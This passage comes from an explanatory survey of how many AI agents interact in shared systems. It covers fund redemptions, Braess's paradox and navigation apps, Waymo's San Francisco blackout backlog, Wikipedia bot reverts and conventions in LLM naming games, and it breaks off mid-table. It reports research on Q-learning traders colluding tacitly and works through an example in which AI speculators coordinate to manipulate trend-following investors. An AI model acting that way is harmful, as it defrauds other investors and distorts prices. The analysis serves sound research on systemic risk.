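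The copies' written reasoning shows why they split. They correctly calculated how many redemptions would make staying unprofitable, such as 20 at a strength of 0.6. But their instructions contained no information about what the other investors expected, so the copies reasoned about this in different ways. Some assumed that everyone would coordinate on the better outcome, and stayed. Others redeemed because they assumed that everyone would play safe, treated the others' choices as a coin toss, or planned for the worst case. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were apparently enough to change which line of reasoning it followed.

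The risk of a total loss hardly affected them, because they compared averages. On this measure they were better investors than the Q-learning agents. They were also harder to predict, which makes it harder for a fund manager to decide how much cash to keep.

The copies reasoned more alike when their information was less exact. In another version, each investor saw only a private estimate of the economy's strength, which could be off by up to 0.05. All 30 copies then expected each of the other investors to redeem if that investor's estimate fell below some threshold, and they followed such a rule themselves. At a true strength of 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed because their estimates differed, not their reasoning. Q-learning agents given private estimates redeemed more than the theory predicts, but did not produce a full run.

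When the researchers removed every reference to funds and money, fewer copies of the model redeemed in the middle range. They suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious.

These results come from one language model in a one-shot game with no market price, and the researchers did not mix the two kinds of agent. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that, in a trading setting, language-model agents relied more on an asset's underlying value than people do and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. Both studies suggest that language models are less prone to panic or mania than one might fear, but they give little reason to expect the same behavior from models connected to a real fund's automatic risk rules.

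### Trading agents that collude

Agents that coordinate well can also hurt other investors even without a crash. Anand and colleagues cite work by Dou and colleagues and by Colliard and colleagues finding that Q-learning traders can learn to collude tacitly, much as the Q-learning sellers did in the pricing experiments.

Collusion among traders means trading too little. Suppose that two traders know a share is worth $112, while everyone else trades it at $100. The price rises by $1 for every thousand shares they buy, and they pay the final price for all of them:

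| First trader buys | Second trader buys | Final price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium. Both traders earn more in the second row, but each has an incentive to buy extra, as in the third. If neither does, the people who sell to them get $106 instead of $108, and the price ends up further from what the share is worth, so anyone who relies on prices to judge companies has worse information.

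As with the pricing programs, the agents may have learned to punish each other, or they may have learned badly. Dou and colleagues call strategies that do not fit any equilibrium "algorithmic stupidity."

More recent work by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein concerns agents that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

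A simple case shows how such a scheme could pay. Suppose that trend-followers add half of every price change on top of it, a loop gain of 0.5:

- Speculators buy and push the price from 100 to 104, at an average cost of 102.
- Trend-followers respond to the rise, then to their own rise, and take the price to 108.
- The speculators sell everything, which lowers the price from 108 to 104, at an average of 106.
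- Trend-followers now sell too, and the price returns to 100.

The speculators make 4 on each share, and the trend-followers lose 4. The share price has risen by 8% and fallen back, although nothing about the company has changed. The scheme needs agents that can plan several moves ahead, because buying raises the price they pay and so the first step looks unprofitable to a short-sighted agent. It also needs some coordination, because each speculator would like to sell slightly before the others, and early sales would end the rise before the trend-followers had pushed it far. Trend-followers who lose money this way may change their rules, which limits how often the scheme can work.

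### Shared views and shared risk rules

Funds can sell at the same time because they hold the same opinion or because they follow the same rule, and these causes affect the feedback loop of selling differently.

Suppose that ten funds use the same forecasting model, which values a share at 5% less than its price. They all sell, and the price falls by about 5%. The model then stops giving a sell signal, and if the price overshoots, it gives a buy signal. The price fall therefore limits itself, although all ten funds lose money together if the forecast is wrong.

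Now suppose the ten funds have different forecasts but the same risk rule: each sells part of its holding if the price drops 5%, and each such sale lowers the price by another 1%. A fall of 4.9% triggers no sales, but a fall of 5% triggers all ten rules, and the resulting sales bring the total fall to 15%. The funds sell without having changed their opinion of the share, and some may think it is now a bargain.

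Giving the funds different limits helps only if the limits are far enough apart. With limits of 5%, 6%, 7% and so on up to 14%, each sale pushes the price down to the next fund's limit, and the fall still reaches 15%. With limits of 5%, 7%, 9% and so on, the first sale takes the fall only to 6%, so no other fund sells.

A regulator worried about every fund using the same language model might therefore require more variety in models and miss the larger danger. Funds using ten different models would still produce the second kind of fall if they all used the same standard risk software. A simulation can help tell the two kinds of fall apart by fixing the agents' forecasts and varying their risk rules, then doing the reverse.

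Similar holdings make either kind of selling more harmful. One fund's forced sale mostly affects other funds that own the same shares, by reducing the value of their portfolios and possibly triggering their risk rules. If funds that adopt AI come to hold more similar portfolios, AI may not be the cause. Funds that buy such tools may already resemble each other in size and strategy, or may all be buying shares that have recently done well. The evidence would be stronger if funds that share a supplier changed their holdings just after it updated its model, while similar funds that use another supplier did not.

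### What central banks are testing

In April 2026, the Bank of England rejected a complaint from Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank planned tests of herding, in which agents sell together and worsen a market fall.

Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, set out the position more fully in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. She is concerned that agents which respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. She also said that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that having a person approve every action is probably unrealistic. Seers took this as a possible move away from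 the Bank's long-held view that existing rules were enough, in the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

The Bank already runs stress exercises over several rounds, in which financial firms learn what others have done and decide how to respond. These exercises are better suited to studying feedback loops than a test in which each firm reports only its first reaction. The Bank is now also experimenting with simulated agents, together with the Deutsche Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks.

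BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which began in June, compares portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with others based on language models, under controlled conditions. The researchers plan to look for the design choices that make agents act alike, measure how much this amplifies a fall under stress, and test ways to reduce it. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has announced no findings.

The comparison with rule-based managers is a good choice because it could help separate shared opinions from shared rules. The project will be less informative about markets where people still make many decisions, since language models are poor substitutes for human traders. Its results will also depend on the models and instructions the researchers choose, as the effect of wording in *Ex Machina* suggests.

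As a more basic step, Anand and colleagues propose requiring firms to report what kinds of AI they use and how they trained them. Without that information, a central bank can simulate a market of language-model agents but cannot tell how closely the simulation resembles the real market.

### Circuit breakers and market-wide stops

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. It directly lowers the loop gain, because programs cannot respond to each other's sales during the pause. It also works whatever the cause of the selling, so Anand and colleagues recommend circuit breakers for markets where regulators do not know how the agents will behave.

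The best evidence that trading pauses work is the five-second pause during the Flash Crash, after which prices recovered. But a single case cannot show how often pauses work, and prices might have recovered at about that time anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind, followed by an auction that collects buy and sell orders and matches them at one price. An auction removes the advantage of being first, so fast firms compete on price instead of speed.

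A circuit breaker can also make people sell sooner. Suppose that an exchange will close for the day if prices fall 10%, and they are already down 8%. An investor who needs cash by the evening might have waited for a better price, but now has to sell before trading stops. The sale brings prices closer to the limit and puts the same pressure on other investors. Economists call this the magnet effect. As prices approach the limit, investors sell more for each further 1% fall, which raises the gain of the selling loop. A learning agent that has been caught by several halts could learn to sell early without being programmed to.

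The danger that traders will rush to act before a halt depends mostly on how long the halt lasts. They have little reason to rush if the market will reopen in five seconds, so the success of the 2010 halt is weak evidence about longer ones. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest triggering pauses when sell orders greatly outnumber buy orders. Most investors would probably find these pauses harder to anticipate than ones triggered by a published price limit, although fast firms that watch the orders closely might still predict them.

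Breeden has raised the stronger possibility of a market-wide limit or stop if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. A market-wide stop would avoid one weakness exposed in 2010, when the pause in the E-mini did not protect individual shares. But it would also prevent investors with no connection to the faulty models from selling, and a broader or longer stop would give investors more reason to sell before it began.

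Switching off only the AI agents would be more precise, but some of them would be buyers. In 2010, high-frequency traders were among the first to buy what was being sold. If a regulator had disconnected them at 2:35 because they were fast and automated, the market would have lost some of its buyers just as the large order arrived.

A pause also has to last long enough for the programs driving the loop to change what they do. Five seconds was enough for traders to reassess a market in which fast firms had been trading contracts with each other every few moments. But a fund whose risk rule recalculates volatility once a day would still have the same order to sell after such a short pause.

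## Navigation apps, robotaxis and shared roads

When navigation apps send too many drivers down the same road, a city can't pause traffic the way an exchange can pause trading when programs all sell at once. Every car on a busy road slightly delays the others, and an app that only finds each driver's fastest route doesn't account for the delay that driver causes.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that, for this reason, a new road can make every journey longer. In a standard version of his example, 4,000 drivers make the same trip each morning and choose between two routes:

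- The northern route starts on a narrow road, which takes (cars/100) minutes, and ends on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes.
- The southern route starts on a wide road, which also takes 45 minutes, and ends on a narrow road, which takes (cars/100) minutes.

The drivers split evenly, because a route with more cars would be slower and some of its drivers would switch. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so every trip takes 65 minutes.

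The city now opens a link from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second, and crossing it takes no time. A driver can now use both narrow roads. The first driver to try this needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow and the narrow roads fill up. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on a wide road. Every driver therefore prefers the narrow roads whatever the others do, and everyone's trip takes 80 minutes.

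This is a Nash equilibrium, since a driver who went back to her old route alone would need 85 minutes. It is also a coordination failure, because everyone would save 15 minutes if they all ignored the link.

The link slows drivers down only when there are more than 3,000 of them. With 2,000 drivers, it would cut every journey from 55 minutes to 40.

### How the benefit changes with adoption

Suppose that the link is a side street known only to the users of a navigation app, and that all of them take it. With 4,000 drivers, the adoption share has this effect on journey times:

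| Drivers using the app | App users' journey (minutes) | Other drivers' journey (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65 | 65 |
| 12.5% | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 25% | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 50% | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 75% | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| All | 80 | – | 80 |

The app shortens the average journey slightly until a quarter of drivers use it, and lengthens it after that. When more than 62.5% of drivers use it, even they take longer than they did before the app existed. They still arrive sooner than everyone else, so none of them has a reason to delete it, and researchers who compared users with non-users would conclude that the app saves time. The table also leaves out the side street's residents, who get the noise and traffic but no faster journey.

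*The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) examines low-emission driving routes in six US cities. Google Maps offers such routes as an option in the United States. According to the paper, one driver's emissions savings barely affect a city's total. If many drivers choose these routes, however, they shift enough traffic to change congestion across the network. A city therefore can't estimate the total benefit by multiplying one driver's savings by the number of users. Low-emission routes also usually take longer, so the share of drivers willing to use them may change as traffic grows.

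### Stale traffic data

When apps estimate travel times from completed journeys, the estimates may also be out of date by the time other drivers act on them.

Suppose 1,000 drivers set out every ten minutes and choose between two identical roads. Each road takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every 100 cars, so an even split gives everyone a 15-minute journey. Now 600 of the drivers start using an app that recommends whichever road was faster for the previous group, while the other 400 still split evenly. If road A was slightly faster last time, it gets 800 cars and takes 18 minutes, while road B takes 12. The app sends the next 600 users to B, which becomes the slower road, and the pattern repeats.

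The app's users always end up on the crowded road and take 18 minutes, while drivers without the app average 15. This differs from Braess's example, where the app gave its users an advantage over other drivers. Measuring the last group's journeys more precisely wouldn't help, because the app has to predict how its own users will respond to its advice. This makes it a case of performative prediction.

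### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Robotaxis that share roads can also share a rule for what to do when they are uncertain. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the outage, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. However, a car sometimes asks a human remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog.

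Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the blackout area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and answers slowed. Because a car waits until someone answers, some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

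Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area as needing outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. The total of 1,593 overstates the effect of the confirmation rule because it includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams and other people's erratic driving.

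The city's own account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the first fire crew to reach the burning substation, and the firefighters had to move the car to let more units in. These reports probably miss many incidents because city staff put their emergency duties ahead of paperwork.

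A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one driverless car. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculated that poor handling of the queue had made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have, but Waymo has not published the data needed to check this.

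### Why the backlog grew

A queue of robotaxis waiting for help can grow quickly even when remote assistants answer most requests. Suppose the cars send 10 requests a minute and the assistants answer 8. The backlog grows by 2 a minute, so 120 cars are waiting after an hour. A car that joins the queue then waits 15 minutes, because the assistants need that long to answer the 120 requests ahead of it.

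If the company then stops taking new passengers and requests fall to 4 a minute, the backlog takes another half hour to clear. This may partly explain why San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

Blocked streets can also create a feedback loop. A car waiting for an answer may trap another, which then asks for help as well. If every five requests cause one more, the loop gain is 0.2, and 7 original requests a minute become 7/(1 − 0.2) = 8.75. Assistants who can answer 8 a minute could handle the original requests but not the total. Waymo reported in its filing that waiting cars added to congestion and that congestion may have caused some of the stops, which supports both halves of the loop. The filing doesn't contain enough information to estimate the gain.

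### Human backup for faults that coincide

A small staff can support a large fleet if the cars need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each need help once every 200 minutes on average, independently of one another. They send an average of 4 requests a minute, and staff who can answer 8 a minute receive more than that in only about 2% of minutes. In a blackout, all the cars meet dark traffic signals at once. If each car then needs help every 80 minutes on average, the fleet sends an average of 10 requests a minute, and the same staff fall further behind over time.

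Growth can make a fleet more vulnerable to this. When requests are independent, their random variation grows only as the square root of their average number. A fleet 100 times larger would send an average of 400 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 20, so staff who could answer 460 a minute would almost always keep up. That is about 15% spare capacity, compared with 100% for the smaller fleet. A manager who planned only for ordinary days could therefore sensibly cut the number of assistants per car. But a blackout that affected the whole fleet would still multiply requests by 2.5, to 1,000 a minute.

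Waymo's experience fits this explanation. It said its checks had worked in smaller outages and that it was adjusting them to its current scale. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company has about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. SFCTA reported that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars, so outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity it had.

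The blackout also overloaded other human backups. Waymo runs a hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews, and city dispatchers called it 31 times that evening. They spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The city's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than usual, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%, so the people who had to move stalled cars were already unusually busy. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer and former safety adviser Missy Cummings called for federal rules to ensure that companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

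Extra remote staff would not have been enough on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes, and some reportedly ran out of battery power, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Tow trucks then got stuck in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours.

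### What regulators have done since the outage

Waymo told the CPUC that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the agency's current rulemaking should address. San Francisco disagreed, and asked for emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. The CPUC has so far made only limited changes. CPUC's *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2026) records that the agency approved an updated Waymo safety plan in August, after the company supplied more information on protecting riders during operational disruptions. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers exemptions, permits and other administrative matters, and has no section on the outage.

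Federal and state officials have been more concerned about blocked emergency crews. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator identified "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. A new California law, which doesn't take effect until July 2028, will introduce local penalties when a robotaxi blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. It will also require companies to provide a local contact who can help at the scene, and to tell cities where their cars are during a system-wide failure. The penalties won't apply to shorter delays, even if many of them together bring traffic to a halt.

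### Spreading route advice

Apps could avoid the swings caused by stale data by dividing their users between roads. Suppose the app in the two-road example starts from an even split and moves 25 users off the slower road for each minute by which it was slower. Each move adds a hundredth of a minute to the travel time on one road and takes a hundredth off the other. A difference of 1 minute therefore becomes a difference of half a minute in the opposite direction, a loop gain of −0.5, and the swings die out. If the app moves 60 users per minute of difference, the gain is −1.2 and the swings grow. Competing apps make this harder because their gains add up, as they did for the two mapping apps that forecast the same journey.

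Randomising routes is another way to keep a fleet from crowding onto one road. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) simulates human drivers and fleets of connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) choosing routes each day. It reports advantages for randomised strategies, but its simulations mostly use simplified formulas for how traffic slows a road.

Spreading drivers across routes works less well in Braess's example. The average journey is shortest when only 500 of the 4,000 drivers use the link, so an app used by everyone would have to hide the link from the other 3,500, whose routes take 22.5 minutes longer. Many of those drivers would probably switch to an app that showed it.

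### Congestion charges

A toll avoids that problem because it changes which route is best for the driver. If people value their time at 50 cents a minute, a toll of $11.25 on the link is equivalent to 22.5 minutes of travel. Exactly 500 drivers then use the link, and the average journey falls from 80 minutes to 64.7, whichever apps people have. Closing the link would reduce it almost as much, to 65 minutes. Counting the toll as well as travel time, drivers are also slightly worse off than before the link opened, unless the city returns the revenue to them.

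The right toll changes with the amount of traffic. A toll can't move a robotaxi that is waiting at a dark traffic signal for a remote assistant's permission to proceed, but a charge for blocking the road could influence how many assistants the company hires beforehand.

### Fleet-level planning

A robotaxi company can send some of its cars by slower routes to speed up the fleet as a whole, without persuading any drivers. The method in *Combining Cooperative Re-Routing with Intersection Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) reduced total travel time by 12.1% in a simulation based on the road network of Sioux Falls. It also coordinated how cars crossed intersections, so better routes may account for only part of the improvement.

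Companies have less reason to reduce delays for other people than for their own cars. If a fleet makes up a tenth of the traffic on a road, nine-tenths of the delay it causes there falls on others. Planning is more clearly in a company's interest when its cars block each other, as they did in San Francisco.

### Fallback rules that do not need a person

Since the outage, Waymo has added alerts for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the invented example, staff alerted after ten minutes would find 20 cars waiting instead of 120. The company can also now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars can cross dark signals with fewer requests. This should help more than a moderate increase in staff, because it reduces the demand for human help when it would otherwise be highest.

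The cars still need a working connection to receive notice of a regional blackout, and a disaster could cut communications as well as power. A rule stored in the car could make it leave the traffic lane if nobody answers within two minutes. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for the state in which a car may stop and wait, since a car stopped in an active lane can be a hazard. But even a good rule for pulling over may fail if many cars need the same few parking spaces.

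Removing the human check also removes a chance to catch the software's mistakes, and cars that share software can repeat the same mistake. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated incidents at construction zones. In one incident, three Waymo robotaxis entered the same closed section of road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

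## Bots and language-model agents on shared platforms

Programs that edit the same web page can undo each other's work. Wikipedia is a good place to study this because it keeps a public record of every edit. Its volunteers write bots, programs that make routine changes such as correcting spelling, reversing vandalism and updating links.

### Counting reverts

A revert undoes an edit by restoring an earlier version of the article. People who revert each other repeatedly are usually in a dispute, so researchers often use reverts to measure conflict. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) applied this measure to bots in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times in those ten years, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Some pairs of bots undid each other's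 edits for years.

Much of the bots' higher revert count comes from their making so many more edits than people do. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that the higher count did not mean that bots fought more. They still described the reverts as fights, and thought they probably happened because volunteers ran their bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners. Most of the reverts involved bots that maintained links between an article and its versions in other languages.

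### What the reverts were for

In March 2013, a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots from English Wikipedia in 20 days. Wikipedia had just moved its language links to a central database, which made the old links in each article redundant, and Addbot's owner had permission to delete them. If every revert counted as conflict, this would be the largest bot fight on record. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) uses this case to argue that most of the reverts counted in the earlier study were maintenance.

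Redirects, which send readers from one title to another, can produce the same illusion. Suppose the title "Union of Burma" redirects to the article "Burma". Editors rename the article "Myanmar", and a bot updates the redirect. If editors later change the name back, another bot updates the redirect again, restoring its earlier version. A researcher would count this as one bot undoing another's work, although both did the same job correctly.

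Geiger and Halfaker classified reverts between bots in seven language editions of Wikipedia, using over 60 patterns in the short notes that bots leave with their edits. In English articles, 45% of the reverts fixed redirects and 49% tidied language links. Across all seven editions, at most 4% were conflicts, even counting every revert they could not classify as a conflict. The share was about 0.5% when they counted only cases where the same two bots reverted each other more than once on a page, with less than 180 days between an edit and its revert.

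Some of the fights were real, including one between CyberBot II and AnomieBOT in July 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references whose web pages were gone, but a bug made it delete part of each reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the references, and CyberBot II damaged them again. The two bots reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times in four days on one article. Each edit triggered an equal and opposite one, so the feedback loop had a gain of about −1. It continued until CyberBot II's owner switched the bot off. The notes on the damaging edits still described them as rescuing sources, so sorting by notes alone could miss such a fight.

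*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still treats reverts between bots as a sign of conflicting instructions, and reports that other bots revert about 2% of bot edits in some editions. The 2% figure is compatible with the reanalysis. If 0.5% of those reverts are conflicts, about one bot edit in 10,000 is reverted because of a conflict. To identify conflict, researchers need to know what each edit was for and whether the bots' tasks were incompatible.

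### How agents settle on a shared name

Wikipedia's bots followed fixed rules on a live platform. Most evidence about groups of language-model agents comes instead from laboratory experiments, where researchers decide which agents meet and what they know. These agents usually have no shared task, unlike the agent teams in MAST.

In the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form, players try to pick the same name as a partner. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with 24 copies of one language model. In each round, two randomly drawn agents each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents saw only their own last five encounters, and their instructions did not mention a larger group.

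Early matches happened by luck. After a match, agents usually tried the same letter with their next partner, so successful letters spread. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole population used one letter by the fifteenth round, while Llama 2 took longer. Everyone using the same letter is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would stop matching its partners.

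### Collective bias and committed minorities

If all letters are equally good and no agent prefers any of them, each letter should win equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with just two letters, Q and M. They first measured how often an agent with no memory chose M, and then ran 40 populations of each model. In a separate test, they started with a population that had settled on one letter and added agents that always chose the other:

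| Model | Agents that chose M with no memory | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

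The bias comes from how agents respond to their experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played Q and then M without a match either time chose M next 55% of the time. An agent that had failed with M and then Q chose Q next only 15% of the time, although the two rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. By the third encounter, M's overall share had risen to 56%. Agents then met M more often and had more success with it, which made them choose it more. A test of single agents without a memory cannot detect this feedback loop.

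The evidence of collective bias is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, and overturning either letter took the same number of committed agents. One would expect both results if the model had little or no collective bias between Q and M.

In similar experiments with people, a committed minority could overturn a convention once it made up about 25% of the group. Among language models, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the convention Q without any committed agents. A platform operator therefore cannot rely on the human figure to judge how many hostile agents a group can withstand. The comparison between models is rough because the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory in this test and the researchers ran each condition only three times.

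### Whether the agents recognise the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such experiments. They showed the instructions to 14 models and asked what the situation resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

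Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models treated the game as having a single opponent. If every agent stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters, and the population would never agree. They also argue that a memorised script would not make a population abandon a working convention.

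The reply is convincing about collective bias and reversals, because knowing the game gives an agent no reason to favour M over Q. It is less convincing about agreement itself, which could come from a learned rule such as "repeat what worked". The origin of the behaviour hardly matters to someone who runs agents on a platform, because the agents converge whether or not they learned to do so from a textbook. It matters more to researchers who use agents to stand in for people.

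Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, later tested 12 open-weight models and found that, in some versions of the game, conventions formed largely because the agents already leaned towards the same names. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of the eight models tested this way took 1.5 to 2.5 times longer to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the order from the start, so this does not explain their results. Convention formation was the only behaviour in the benchmark that held up well when the set-up changed, though one model stopped forming conventions when the description of the agent's character appeared as a table instead of a sentence.

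### Larger groups

The strength of a collective bias depends on the size of the group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible sequence of recent encounters. They then used these probabilities to simulate agents without running the models again, which let them study populations of thousands.

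When populations of GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest population size shown, and in 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the population grew. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out as the group grows, leaving a slight asymmetry in the agents' responses to decide it. The size at which the outcome became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

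The direction of the bias can also change. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same individual tendencies, but in populations, agents running two of the models settled on "her" and agents running the other two settled on "his". A developer who tested one agent, or a group of five, could therefore predict the wrong outcome for a larger deployment.

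### Newer and mixed models

All these populations contained copies of a single model, but real platforms mix strong models with cheaper ones. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, tested mixtures from seven model families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5. In their version of the game, one agent says a meaningless five-letter label and another adds it to a memory of the last 20 labels it heard. The agents get no reward for agreeing. Each agent starts with its memory filled with copies of the label assigned to its model.

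The populations still tended to agree, and in every family the most capable model's label won most often. When 12 agents of a larger model met 12 of a smaller one, the larger model's label won 81% of trials for Claude 5, 83% for Qwen 3.5, and 67% for both GPT-5 and Gemma 4. The labels of three similarly sized models from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, close to an even split.

Minegishi and colleagues think larger models win because they repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently. They keep using their own label for longer, while smaller models adopt the labels they receive. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers estimated each model's strength from the same runs they were trying to explain.

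No label was correct, so the stronger models did not prevail by being right. A developer who adds cheap models to a team to get independent opinions may find that those models adopt the strong model's view instead. The experiment did not test whether the cheap models would also do this when the strong model was wrong and they had evidence against it.

### Groups that settle against their own leaning

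Agents can also conform on questions where they do have a preference. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave 50 copies of a model a choice between two opinions, A and B. At each step, one agent saw what all the others currently supported and chose again. Let *m* be the group's balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose A almost always followed the same curve:

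$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)\right]$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own bias towards A.

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. If the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A 69% of the time, and a large group moves to almost complete support for A. But if fewer than about 28% of agents support A at the start, conformity outweighs the bias, and about 94% of the group ends up supporting B. The loop gain at a balance point, *β*(1 − *m*²), is about 1.6 at the 28% tipping point, so small shifts grow, and below 0.5 at either final state, so they die out.

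This trap exists only when the bias is weak enough relative to conformity. With conformity *β* at 2, the trap disappears once the bias *h* exceeds about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues found that over 60% of opinion pairs could trap groups of Gemma 3 27B agents, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT.

The experiments also included stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. On a question about how to classify gender, adding 35 of them to a group of 50 moved the group to the opinion it would not have reached from an even split, and it stayed there after the stubborn agents left. On energy policy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The paper warns about small numbers of adversarial agents, but 35 is large relative to a group of 50. It also calls a group misaligned whenever the group goes against the model's own leaning, even if that leaning is undesirable.

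### Fishing and supply chains

The naming game rewards agents for agreeing, but in Fishbanks, a teaching game, each player is tempted to catch more fish than is good for the group. Players run companies that fish the same ocean, and each round they decide how many boats to send. The fish reproduce slowly, so if everyone overfishes, the stock collapses and all the companies lose, which is a coordination failure.

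*Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), an MIT Media Lab article, describes this game with six identical agents, each trying to maximise its own catch over 35 rounds. In one version, agents shared their decisions and reasons with their neighbours. In the other, which used the Ripple Effect Protocol, each agent also shared how its decision would change under different conditions. Software combined these messages and sent the result to each agent before its next decision.

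| | Decisions and reasons only | Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
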